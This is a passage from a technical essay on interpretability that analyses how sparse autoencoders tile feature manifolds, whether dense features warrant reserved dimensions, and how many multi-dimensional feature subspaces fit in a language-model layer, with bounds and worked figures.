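Whether an SAE keeps tiling depends on what else it could do with the latents. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy orthogonal subspaces, so the total loss is

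Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is the density of feature i and nᵢ the number of latents assigned to it. A one-dimensional on-off feature needs only one latent. If all features are of this kind, an SAE with n latents represents the n most common ones. A manifold, meaning a curved set of values such as a circle or sphere, may instead have a loss that falls slowly, in proportion to nᵢ^(−β).

They also assume that the density of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). After n latents on one common manifold, another latent there reduces the loss by an amount of order n^(−(1+β)). After n latents on separate features, a latent for the next most common feature reduces the loss by an amount of order n^(−(1+α)). For large n, tiling the manifold therefore reduces the loss more if β is smaller than α. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the number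 of features per latent tends to zero. If β is larger than α, the number of features grows in proportion to the number of latents.

A single manifold can take up most of the latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with β much smaller than α. About 97 million of the 100 million latents went to that manifold.

The number of latents at which the manifold holds half of them is very sensitive to α. In the simulation's set-up, each half then contains (1/β)^(1/(α−β)) latents. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, which absorbed at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. With that β, the manifold reaches half at about 1,600 latents in total if α = 0.5, about 61,000 if α = 0.34, and more than 10⁶⁵ if α = 0.07.

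Nobody knows α for real features. Michaud and colleagues offer the values 0.07 and 0.34, which are exponents from language model scaling laws, as a highly speculative guide. They also suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents are active in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. That range does not follow from their own definition, because the measured frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and setting these equal to −(1+α) makes α negative. A negative α would put the SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold, although tiling itself could distort the frequencies.

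The same experiments also provide the strongest evidence against a takeover. When the points' distance from zero also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each half of an axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this geometry more realistic because features vary in intensity, but they leave open whether real SAEs are affected. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs in practice mix tiling with compact groups of latents.

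Peng and colleagues also prove a more optimistic theorem about larger SAEs, in which dictionaries of increasing size recover more of the most common features. In their experiments, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. But the theorem covers only dictionaries that meet the isometry condition, which forbids three directions in one plane whenever k is at least two. Ordinary SAE training does not impose this constraint. The matches are also ambiguous, because they required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a direction in a coarsely tiled plane could match one of the finer tiles in a larger SAE.

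### Directions per dimension

Suppose a layer of width 4,096 consists of 2,048 orthogonal planes with one circular feature in each. The features don't interfere with each other, so nothing is in superposition. An SAE with four latents per circle would give two directions per dimension, and one with 24 per circle would give twelve. This ratio measures how finely the SAE divides the activations, which depends on the SAE's size and sparsity penalty as well as on the layer.

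Guha's estimate for Llama 2 7B corresponds to nearly 10,000 directions per dimension, but it measures how many directions would fit at an assumed overlap, not how many the model uses. Neither figure shows how many quantities can vary independently or how many can be read at once.

The capacity measure of Scherlis and colleagues removes the inflation in the example. Each of the 24 directions in a plane has a capacity of 1/12, so their total capacity is two, the same as for two perpendicular axes. But applying this correction to a trained network requires knowing which latents share a subspace, and a list of separate directions does not contain that information.

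## The case for reserving dimensions for dense features

If dense features share dimensions with sparse ones, each dense feature adds one to the active count k, and the width that guarantees a linear readout grows with k². Alternatively, we can reserve some dimensions for the dense features and let the sparse features share the rest. A hundred one-dimensional dense features then take up a hundred dimensions, however often they are active.

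### Which dense features are costly

High density alone does not make a feature take up much capacity. A feature with the same value on every input adds the same vector to every activation vector, and a readout can cancel that offset by subtracting a constant.

A yes-or-no feature with a density of 0.99 needs little more capacity than one with a density of 0.01. Its contribution is za, where z is 0 or 1 and a is the feature's vector. This equals a − (1 − z)a, which is a constant vector plus a feature that points the opposite way and has a density of 0.01. In a layer that processes mostly English text, for example, the feature "in English" becomes the sparse feature "not in English". With this relabelling, no yes-or-no feature has an effective density above one half. Relabelling also works for graded features that stay at one default value on most inputs, because only departures from the default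 then count as activity.

A feature's energy is the average squared length of its contribution to the activation vector, after subtracting the mean contribution. A yes-or-no feature with density p and a direction of length one has energy p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 at densities of 0.01 and 0.99, and it peaks at 0.25 when the density is 0.5.

Two kinds of feature are still hard to store in superposition. Relabelling helps little with yes-or-no features that are active about half the time. Features that are always active with varying values, such as a word's position in a text, have no default value to subtract.

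A constant offset helps somewhat even when a yes-or-no feature is active about half the time. If a readout subtracts half of the feature's contribution, the remaining value is +1/2 or −1/2, which halves the worst-case interference. A hundred such features would then add 50 to the active count instead of 100. Together with 20 sparse features, they would require about 12 times the width needed for the sparse features alone, instead of 36 times. The dense features of the example layer already have mean zero, so an offset does not help them.

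### Dense features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks either ignored a feature, stored it in superposition or gave it a dimension of its own. Their simplest test had two features and one dimension. They varied the density of both features and the importance of the second, meaning how heavily its errors counted in training. When the features were dense, the network gave the dimension to the more important one and ignored the other. When they were sparse enough, it could store both in opposite directions, and the switch between these outcomes was abrupt.

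"Toy Models of Superposition" describes networks trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the density changed, the number of dimensions per stored feature tended to stay at one or one half. At one dimension per feature, a network stores only about 30 features and drops the rest.

Most of these experiments used features of equal density, so they do not show how a network treats a few dense features among many sparse ones. In one experiment that comes closer, five features with a density of 0.05 formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions, and when Elhage and colleagues made one feature denser, the other four moved away from it.

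In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features with unequal densities. More frequent features took up more of the dimensions and received less interference. Networks too narrow to store everything were more likely to drop rare features than frequent ones. However, the most frequent feature in their main example was active on only 0.5% of inputs, about five times the average. The experiment therefore supports a gradual preference for frequent features but provides little evidence about densities of 10% or more.

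In such networks, a feature has to be quite dense before it gets a dimension to itself. Guo and colleagues give formulas for the benefit and the harm of storing an extra feature opposite an existing one. For independent features of equal density, the two are equal at a density of 1/3 if the features are on or off, and at 4/7 if active values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Two features with a density of 0.3 would therefore share a dimension. But features can only share a dimension this way if their values are non-negative, and the dense features of the example layer take both signs.

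### Removing dense features from every readout

For linear readouts, a short argument shows how many dimensions reservation uses. Let U be the subspace spanned by the directions of all dense features, and let D be its dimension. If the readout vector bᵢ of every sparse feature is orthogonal to U, all dense terms vanish from bᵢ·x, whatever the values, densities or correlations of the dense features. The sparse features then have to be read in the remaining d − D dimensions.

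The stored directions of the sparse features need not be orthogonal to U. Let P be the projection that removes a vector's component in U. Since bᵢ is orthogonal to U, bᵢ·aⱼ equals bᵢ·(Paⱼ), so the readouts depend only on the projected directions. For the same reason, the codes that Garg and colleagues construct can have overlapping stored directions.

The projection substantially weakens only sparse features that lie largely inside U. If the projection halves a direction's length, the readout must be twice as large to recover the value, which also doubles the interference. A random direction in the example layer loses only 1.2% of its length when the projection removes 100 dimensions.

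The dense features can be read out exactly if their directions are orthogonal to one another and the sparse features' directions are orthogonal to U. If the sparse directions are random instead, 20 active sparse features cause a typical error of 0.07 on each dense readout.

The earlier guarantees for sparse features apply with d − D in place of d. The guaranteed number of directions with overlap up to δ becomes exp((d − D)δ²/4), so reserving D dimensions divides that number by exp(Dδ²/4). In the example layer at an overlap of 0.3, reserving 100 dimensions divides the number by e^2.25, or about 9.5, which still leaves about 10³⁹ directions. At an overlap of 0.116, where a million directions just fit before any dimensions are reserved, the number falls only by a factor of 1.4.

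The benefit for linear readout is far larger. The sufficient width becomes

D + 4k² log N/ε²,

where k and N now count only sparse features. For the example layer at a tolerance of one half, this is about 88,500 dimensions, compared with 3.2 million when the dense features count towards k. Raising k from 20 to 21 adds about 9,000 dimensions to the formula, whereas reserving room for one dense feature adds one.

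At the layer's actual width of 4096, the guarantee with reservation covers up to four active sparse features along with any number of active dense ones. Without reservation, it covers up to four active features in total, which is fewer than the 30 dense features active on average in the example layer.

If dense values can be arbitrarily large and vary independently, a linear readout with bounded error cannot respond to the D dense directions at all, because even a small response would push the error past the tolerance for some input. The lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove then applies to the remaining d − D dimensions, so the total width must be at least D plus a term of order k² log(N/k)/log k.

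### When a reserved dimension pays for itself

Each dimension reserved for a dense feature is one that the sparse features can no longer use. Whether reserving it is worthwhile on typical inputs depends on the average interference, not on a guarantee that holds for every input.

Guo and colleagues approximate the interference on a feature as random noise. When features far outnumber dimensions and have nearly random directions, the variance of this noise is the number of active features times their mean square, divided by the width d. For uncorrelated features with different densities and mean squares, the variance is S/d, where S is the features' total energy. This assumes a readout vector of length one.

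Now suppose the layer reserves r dimensions for an r-dimensional feature of energy e. The remaining features have a total energy of S − e and share d − r dimensions, so the variance becomes (S − e)/(d − r). This is smaller than S/d exactly when

e > rS/d.

A feature should therefore have its own dimensions if its energy per dimension exceeds the layer's average. This rule comes from an original calculation based on the variance formula, not from a published result, and it holds only for linear readout.

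In the example layer, the sparse features have a total energy of 20 and the dense features 30, so S is 50 and the threshold is 0.012 per dimension. Each dense feature has an energy of 0.3, 25 times the threshold. Reserving 100 dimensions reduces the variance from 50/4096 to 20/3996, and the standard deviation from about 0.11 to 0.07.

That small change has a large effect on a readout that has to pick out 20 active features from a million. Suppose a feature counts as active when its readout exceeds one half in absolute value. If the interference is roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.11 produces between five and ten false alarms per input, while 0.07 produces one or two per million inputs.

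Reserving dimensions helps this much because the dense features hold 60% of the energy but need only 2.4% of the dimensions. In general, it multiplies the variance by the share of energy left in superposition divided by the share of dimensions left unreserved. If the dense features in a real layer had little energy, reserving dimensions for them would hardly change the variance.

Density is therefore only a rough guide to which features should get their own dimension. In the example layer, once the 100 dense features have their own dimensions, the threshold for the next feature is 0.005. A feature with mean zero and a mean square of one when active would reach that threshold at a density of 0.5%. A much rarer feature could reach it too if its values were large enough.

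### Dense latents in language models

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tests whether language models have a dense subspace of this kind. SAEs often learn latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens, even though their training rewards sparsity. Sun and colleagues defined dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and asked whether they reflect the model's activations or are a by-product of SAE training.

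Researchers trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They repeated the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

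Removing the dense subspace left almost no dense latents in the new SAE, while the control still had many. The number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not reduce it. These results are good evidence that the density comes from the activations. Removing the subspace is also the projection used in the reservation argument. The argument requires what remains to be sparse, and the remaining activations looked sparse.

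Many sparse features concentrated in the same subspace could produce the same result, so the experiment does not show that each dense latent corresponds to one dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures. They also note that the latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the individual features. This misalignment would not affect the number of reserved dimensions, which depends only on the subspace.

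Using other SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer, they found six kinds of dense latent.

| Kind | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | the current topic or entity, which differs between texts | steering the model along the latent's direction changes the topic of its output |
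| Nullspace | in at least one case, how uncertain the model's prediction is | removing the direction makes the prediction more certain |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | prediction score of about 0.8 for many in early layers, where chance is 0.5 |
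| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

These categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Position is the clearest example of a feature with a reason to be dense. Every token has a position, and predicting when a sentence will end, for instance, requires it.

Dense features seem to need few dimensions. At layer 25, the alphabet group contains 21 dense latents, which is 20% of the total, so there are about 105 dense latents. Even if each needed its own dimension, they would take up less than 5% of the model's 2304 dimensions. Sun and colleagues report that the last two layers have more dense latents than the middle layers.

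The nullspace latents come closest to showing that a trained network reserves dimensions for dense features. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. Some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores, and about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 are partly aligned with the ten directions that affect them least. The required alignment is loose, however, because the cut-off is only 0.2, and a latent entirely within those directions would have a value of about 1.

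The same latents also show a limit of the projection argument, because a dense feature can change the scale of all readouts even if every readout vector is orthogonal to it. Before the unembedding, the model divides the activation vector by its overall size. A large component in a direction the unembedding ignores therefore shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of nullspace latents, the prediction became more certain. The effect was much weaker when they held the divisor fixed.

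### Are opposing latents a training failure?

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. For each latent, Sun and colleagues searched for another whose directions were opposite in both the encoder, which computes the latents' activations, and the decoder, which uses them to reconstruct the activation vector. Most latents with a density above 0.3 had a partner with a score above 0.9, where 1 means exactly opposite. They found similar patterns in GPT-2 and with two types of SAE. They conclude that an SAE uses both latents of a pair to represent one line.

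An earlier account was less favourable. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inspected the densest latents in many SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same few kept recurring:

- one that grew stronger later in the text (about 40% density)
- one that was stronger earlier in the text, except at the first token (35%)
- one for the first token (30%)
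- one for repetitive text (20%)

Gao and colleagues often found opposing pairs among the ten densest latents, in which the less dense latent looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs were optimisation failures, in which the less dense latent cancels out spurious activations of the other.

The conjecture is about the pairs, not dense latents in general. The same dense latents recur across differently trained SAEs, which supports the view that they reflect something in the model.

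Cancellation requires both latents to be active on the same input. If their encoder directions are opposite, an input that activates one usually suppresses the other, unless their biases are large enough to allow both. Sun and colleagues found opposite encoder directions, which counts against cancellation as a general explanation.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that a pair can be the best solution rather than a failure. The analysis uses an idealised SAE that represents a single varying number. Activations cannot be negative, training penalises their sum, and the SAE can add a constant offset. When reconstruction is nearly exact, the activations sum to the distance between the number and the offset. This distance is smallest on average when the offset is the number's median.

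If the number takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, that value is the median and all other values lie above it, so one latent is enough. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two opposite latents. Dorrell proves that adding more latents cannot reduce the loss, even if some values form a distant cluster. Each latent in a pair is active on at most half of the inputs, which fits the observation that dense latents rarely exceed a density of 50%.

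This also shows why a latent's density can differ from that of the feature it represents. An always-active feature can appear as two latents with densities of up to one half. If a dense feature in the example layer has values symmetric around zero, it would appear as two latents with a density of 15% each. Counting each dense latent as one dimension would then overestimate the reserved space by a factor of two.

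Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear when negative activations are allowed, as expected if they arise because activations cannot be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related case on synthetic data containing pairs of features that point in opposite directions and never occur together. An ordinary SAE needed two latents per pair, while one that allowed negative activations needed only one. The data was built to contain these pairs, so the test shows that a signed latent can represent such a pair but not that language models contain them. A line takes up one reserved dimension whether it holds one signed feature or two features that exclude each other.

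Gao and colleagues' conjecture may still be correct for the first-token latent. Their texts were 64 tokens long, so the first-token feature has a density of only 1/64, and Dorrell's result would predict a single latent for it. Yet the latent was active on about 30% of tokens, mostly at low values that looked meaningless, and it seemed to always have an opposing partner. A plausible explanation is that the partner cancels the unwanted activations. Dorrell's proof also does not cover these SAEs directly, because they limit the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of activations.

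### Directions that change with context

The projection argument works only if the dense features stay in one fixed subspace. The context-binding latents seem at first to conflict with this, because their meaning changes from text to text. In one text, Sun and colleagues found that a pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

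Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations along such a line while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best-performing pairs, it could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Selecting the best pairs makes the contrast look stronger. They also acknowledge that an abstract feature with no simple description could behave this way.

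If this interpretation is right, the same line can represent a different concept in each text, so the change in concept does not require reserving more dimensions.

A dense feature whose direction changes with context would be harder to accommodate. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of inputs and uses a different, unrelated direction in each of m equally common contexts. It then needs m reserved dimensions, each with an energy of 0.3/m. When m exceeds about 60, this energy falls below the example layer's threshold of 0.005, and it is better to treat the feature as many sparse ones than to reserve dimensions for it.

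Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace also changes with depth. It is similar across layers 0 to 4, different but stable across layers 10 to 22, and changes again near the end of the model. For a bound on a single layer, this only means that the reserved subspace must be found separately for each layer.

### Intermediate densities

Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of latent density is approximately normally distributed. Real densities therefore vary continuously rather than falling into two clearly separate groups, so a cut-off at 10% is a convention.

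The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, and found many dense latents when they allowed 512 latents to be active at once. These SAEs behaved more like principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, and their latents were noticeably less interpretable. So a count of dense latents from one SAE is not a reliable measure of D.

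The energy rule gives a cut-off even when densities vary smoothly. One reserves dimensions for features in descending order of energy per dimension, and stops when the next feature's energy per dimension is below the average energy per remaining dimension. The benefit of reserving dimensions depends heavily on how fast the densities decline.

Suppose a layer of width 4096 has a million one-dimensional features with mean zero and a mean square of one when active, and density falls as a power of rank. With the exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured for Gemma SAEs, −0.57 and −0.74, the rule reserves about 15 and 106 dimensions respectively, which reduces interference variance by at most 5%. With an exponent of −1.5, it reserves about 1,400 dimensions and removes 97% of the variance. But a decline this steep cannot hold for all features in a layer with dozens active at once, because fewer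 than three would be active on average.

Large values can matter more than density. Gao and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, except in the earliest layers and the last. In texts of 64 tokens, a feature that accounts for most of that length has more energy than all other features combined, although its density is below 2%. The benefit of reserving a dimension for it would be several hundred times the loss from making that dimension unavailable to other features.

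A linear readout can also reduce its response to each dense direction according to that direction's energy, rather than apply a strict cut-off. If the sparse features produce an interference variance of v in every direction, and the dense directions are orthogonal, the best linear readout scales its component along a dense direction of energy e by v/(v + e). In the example layer, this leaves 1.6% of the component along each dense direction, so removing it completely is close to optimal. If a feature's energy equals v, the best readout keeps half of the component along that feature's direction.

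## The case for counting multi-dimensional features as subspaces

Reserved dimensions handle features that are active too often, but they do not help with sparse features whose values are vectors of r numbers. Splitting each vector into r one-dimensional features gives a valid guarantee for linear readout, but the sufficient width grows with r². Most of that growth comes from the method of proof. If we instead treat each feature as a subspace and measure the overlap between subspaces, the sufficient width grows no faster than r.

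### The multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis

Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis with subspaces as its units. In their version, an activation vector is a sum Σ Vᵢfᵢ over many more than d sparse, low-dimensional and irreducible features, and the subspaces of any two features overlap by at most δ.

A count of subspaces does not depend on the choice of axes. The days-of-the-week circle in GPT-2 counts as one feature with r = 2, whether an SAE covers it with 4 latents or 24. For a given r, the number of features the hypothesis allows depends on how many r-dimensional subspaces fit into d dimensions with overlaps of at most δ.

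### Grouping nearly orthogonal vectors

Engels and colleagues prove that about (1/r)·exp(Cdδ²/r²) subspaces fit, for some constant C. They start with a large set of unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are at most δ₀ and split it into groups of r, each spanning one subspace. They then bound the overlap between two subspaces as follows.

1. Any unit vector in a subspace is a combination of the r basis vectors. Gershgorin's theorem locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from the absolute values of its entries. Here it implies that the squared coefficients of the combination sum to at most 1/(1 − rδ₀).
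2. The absolute values of the r coefficients therefore sum to at most √(r/(1 − rδ₀)).
3. The inner product of two unit vectors from different subspaces is a sum of r² terms, one for each pair of basis vectors. Replacing every basis inner product by its maximum, δ₀, gives a bound of rδ₀/(1 − rδ₀).

Keeping this bound at δ requires δ₀ = δ/(r(1 + δ)), and the square of that figure brings r² into the exponent.

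In this proof, Gershgorin's theorem contributes only the denominator, which has little effect when rδ₀ is small. The factor r, which does weaken the bound, comes from the last two steps, but like the theorem they use only the sizes of the entries. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) gets the same factor directly from Gershgorin's theorem, by applying it to the r-by-r matrix of inner products between two groups of vectors. The result is that the matrix's largest singular value is at most r times its largest entry. The singular value reaches this limit only if all r² inner products have the maximum size and compatible signs. For r = 6, that requires 36 extreme values at once, and even one is rare in a random arrangement.

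The loss is severe at realistic sizes. The coin-flip argument for single directions gives C = 1/4. With this constant, a width of 4096, δ = 0.3 and r = 6, the bound is 0.76, so the theorem does not guarantee even one subspace, although 682 six-dimensional subspaces fit at right angles to each other.

The theorem also contains an upper limit, but it is exp(C(d − rδ log(1/δ))) in the statement and exp(C(d − r)δ² log(1/δ)) at the end of the proof. If the constants were equal, the first exponent would be about nine times the second at δ = 0.3 and r = 6, making the stated limit much weaker.

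The proof of the stronger limit has a gap. It uses Alon's theorem that at most exp(Cdδ² log(1/δ)) vectors with overlaps up to δ fit into d dimensions. Engels and colleagues fill each r-dimensional subspace with exp(Crδ² log(1/δ)) such vectors and compare the total with the limit for the whole layer. But the theorem gives only an upper bound and does not show that any arrangement reaches it, let alone with the same constant.

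A simpler argument avoids the problem. Taking an orthonormal basis for each of the N r-dimensional subspaces gives Nr vectors with overlaps of at most δ, so N is at most the limit for single directions divided by r. The gap therefore makes little practical difference when r is small compared with d.

### Random subspaces and test vectors

A random arrangement gives a much better guarantee. Suppose we draw N subspaces of dimension r at random. We can check the overlap of two of them using only finitely many test vectors in each.

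A standard volume argument shows that we can choose 9ʳ test vectors in each subspace so that every unit vector in the subspace is within 1/4 of one of them. Suppose the overlap of two subspaces is m, attained by unit vectors u and v. Replacing u with the nearest test vector changes the inner product by at most m/4, and so does replacing v. Some pair of test vectors therefore has an inner product of at least m/2. So if no pair has an inner product above δ/2, the overlap is at most δ.

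Each test vector points in a uniformly random direction, so the chance that a given pair exceeds δ/2 is at most 2exp(−dδ²/8). There are 81ʳ pairs of test vectors for each pair of subspaces and fewer than N²/2 pairs of subspaces. The expected number of failures is below one, so some draw has none, as long as

N ≤ 9⁻ʳ exp(dδ²/16).

At d = 4096, δ = 0.3 and r = 6, this guarantees about 19,000 subspaces. The dimension r no longer divides the exponent, and increasing r by one divides the guaranteed number by nine.

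The spacing of 1/4 keeps the formula simple but makes the bound much looser than necessary. With a spacing of 0.02, each subspace needs up to 101ʳ test vectors, but their inner products may reach 0.96δ instead of δ/2. The guaranteed number of subspaces becomes 101⁻ʳ exp(0.2304dδ²), or about 7 × 10²⁴ in the same case. Both bounds are original calculations using standard tools.

A deterministic construction also does better than grouping. Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, describe a version that goes back to earlier work on packings. For r = 6, the construction divides the layer into six blocks of 682 dimensions, leaves four dimensions unused, and uses nearly orthogonal directions p₁, …, p_N in 682 dimensions. Subspace i contains all vectors that have a multiple of pᵢ in every block, where the multiples can differ between blocks. The inner product of two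 unit vectors from subspaces i and j is pᵢ·pⱼ times the inner product of their lists of multiples, so the subspaces overlap by exactly |pᵢ·pⱼ|. The number of subspaces is therefore the number of directions that fit into d/r dimensions, and the exponent falls by a factor of r instead of r².

The table compares the guarantees at a width of 4096 and an overlap of 0.3.

| Arrangement | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 6 |
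|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces at right angles | 2,048 | 1,024 | 682 |
| Groups of nearly orthogonal vectors | 417,000 | 7.6 | 0.76 |
| Random subspaces, test spacing 1/4 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 19,000 |
| The same directions copied into r blocks | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| Random subspaces, test spacing 0.02 | 8 × 10³² | 7 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁴ |

These figures weaken a conclusion that Engels and colleagues draw from their theorem. Noting the large gap between their lower and upper bounds, they suggest that if the lower bound is reasonably tight, models have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible. But the lower bound is far from tight. Models still have an incentive to save dimensions, but using r-dimensional features does not divide the exponent by r².

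They also note that their proof treats every feature as having the largest dimension in the layer, whereas many real features may need only one. The random-subspace argument can handle mixed dimensions. A feature of dimension rᵢ has 9^rᵢ test vectors, and the arrangement exists as long as the total across features is at most exp(dδ²/16). At the same width and overlap, that limit is about 10¹⁰. A million one-dimensional features need 9 million test vectors and 10,000 six-dimensional features need 5.3 billion, so all of them fit together.

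### How much subspaces have to overlap

Mathematicians study the same question as packing in the Grassmannian, the space of all r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The goal is to place N subspaces so that the two closest are as far apart as possible. *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (2007) lists several distances, which lead to different packing problems. All of them depend on the principal angles between two subspaces. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of VᵢᵀVⱼ, and the overlap δ is the largest of them. The spectral distance, √(1 − δ²), depends only on the smallest angle. The chordal distance combines all r angles.

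Calderbank and colleagues also study random subspaces. They let r and d grow in a fixed proportion, with r below d/2, and allow a number of subspaces that is polynomial in d. The largest overlap then almost certainly stays below a small multiple of √(r/d), where the multiple is about 2.3 when r/d is small. Random subspaces therefore come within a constant factor of the best possible overlap. The theorem does not give an exponential number of subspaces or cover a fixed r in a growing layer.

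The best possible overlap follows from Shi and colleagues' lower bound on total overlap, applied to the Nr vectors in orthonormal bases of all N subspaces. Vectors in the same basis are orthogonal and add nothing to the total, so

Σ ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ‖² ≥ Nr(Nr − d)/d,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different subspaces, and ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles. The largest of r squared cosines is at least their average, so some pair must overlap by at least

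√((Nr − d)/(d(N − 1))).

Calderbank and colleagues derive this bound from the chordal distance. For a million six-dimensional subspaces at a width of 4096, the bound is 0.038, while the random construction guarantees an overlap of at most 0.21. The bound is reached only if all principal angles between all pairs of subspaces are the same, which is possible for at most about 8.4 million such subspaces.

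Structured arrangements of planes can bring the largest overlap close to its minimum. In one of their numerical examples, Calderbank and colleagues placed 2,048 planes in 128 dimensions with overlaps of either 0 or 0.125, where the minimum for the largest overlap is 0.123. They then tried to identify the active planes with one-step thresholding, which projects the vector onto every plane and keeps the planes with the longest projections. This method missed fewer active planes with the structured arrangement than with random planes.

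Unlike the maximum, the total is almost the same for a good arrangement as for a random one. The squared cosines between two random subspaces sum to r²/d on average. For a million six-dimensional subspaces, this is only 0.07% above the minimum average.

### The leverage of a subspace

The total-overlap inequality applies to the whole layer, while leverage describes how much of the layer each feature gets. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses leverage for single directions. If the directions aⱼ span the layer and S = Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ, the leverage of direction i is hᵢ = aᵢᵀS⁻¹aᵢ. The leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to d. For the best linear readout that responds to feature i with strength one, the squared responses to the other features sum to exactly 1/hᵢ − 1.

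The definition of leverage extends to subspaces. Let S = Σ VⱼVⱼᵀ and the leverage hᵢ be the trace of the r-by-r matrix VᵢᵀS⁻¹Vᵢ. This matrix is a diagonal block of a projection, so its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and the leverage lies between 0 and r. A subspace at right angles to all others has leverage r. The leverages sum to the rank of S, which is at most d.

For an r-dimensional feature with leverage hᵢ, the squared responses of the best readout sum to at least r(r/hᵢ − 1). With N subspaces, the average leverage is d/N whatever their dimension. In a layer of width 4096 with a million features, the average is 0.0041 for both lines and six-dimensional subspaces, but in a six-dimensional subspace it is divided among six coordinates. At that leverage, the minimum sum of squared responses is 243 for a line and about 8,800 for a six-dimensional subspace.

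SAEs produce inflated counts when they cover a circle with many latents. Like the capacity measure of Scherlis and colleagues, leverage corrects this, but only if we know which latents belong together. A group of latents that spans r dimensions has a total leverage of at most r, however many latents it contains.

Trained dictionaries distribute leverage unevenly. Borobia and colleagues analysed 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from SAEs, and calculated the ratio of the least possible interference in each to the theoretical minimum for its shape. The ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, while those for random directions in matching shapes were at most 1.0005. SAEs trained the same way on a randomly initialised model had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, so the excess mostly reflects what the model had learned. Groups of latents that share a few dimensions would produce uneven leverage,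 but so would other kinds of crowding.

### From packing to linear readout

Small overlaps between subspaces lead directly to a guarantee for linear readout. To read feature i, multiply x by Vᵢᵀ. If the value vectors have length at most one, as points on a unit circle do, each other active feature changes the result by a vector of length at most δ. With k active features, the error is at most kδ, so an overlap of ε/k keeps it within ε. Putting this overlap into the first random-subspace bound gives a sufficient width of

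16k²(log N + r log 9)/ε².

Counting each feature as a subspace gives a sufficient width of order k²(log N + r), compared with k²r² log(Nr) for counting its coordinates separately. For small r, the constants matter. The table gives the sufficient widths for a million features with 20 active at a time and a tolerance of one half.

| r | Separate coordinates | Copied directions | Random subspaces, test spacing 1/4 | Random subspaces, test spacing 0.02 |
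|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 371,000 | 177,000 | 466,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 1,557,000 | 354,000 | 579,000 | 224,000 |
| 6 | 3,596,000 | 531,000 | 691,000 | 288,000 |

With the coarse test vectors, splitting planes into coordinates still gives the better guarantee. At r = 4 and r = 6, every subspace method gives a better guarantee than splitting. For one-dimensional features, 88,000 dimensions suffice. Six-dimensional features need about 3.3 times that width under the best of these bounds, and 41 times if we split them into coordinates.

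The advantage shrinks if each coordinate can range from −1 to 1, because value vectors can then be as long as √r. This multiplies the widths in the three subspace columns by r. The widths in the last column, now 320,000 for r = 2 and about 1.7 million for r = 6, are still below those given by the coordinate formula.

None of these widths is close to the example layer's. At 4096 dimensions and with value vectors of length at most one, the finer random-subspace bound covers two active six-dimensional features at a time, compared with four one-dimensional ones. The coordinate formula does not cover even one six-dimensional feature. A random draw of subspaces is also a random draw of coordinates, so the two methods can describe the same layer. Counting by subspace lets us prove more about the arrangement, though it does not make more features fit.

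### Whether the dependence on r is necessary

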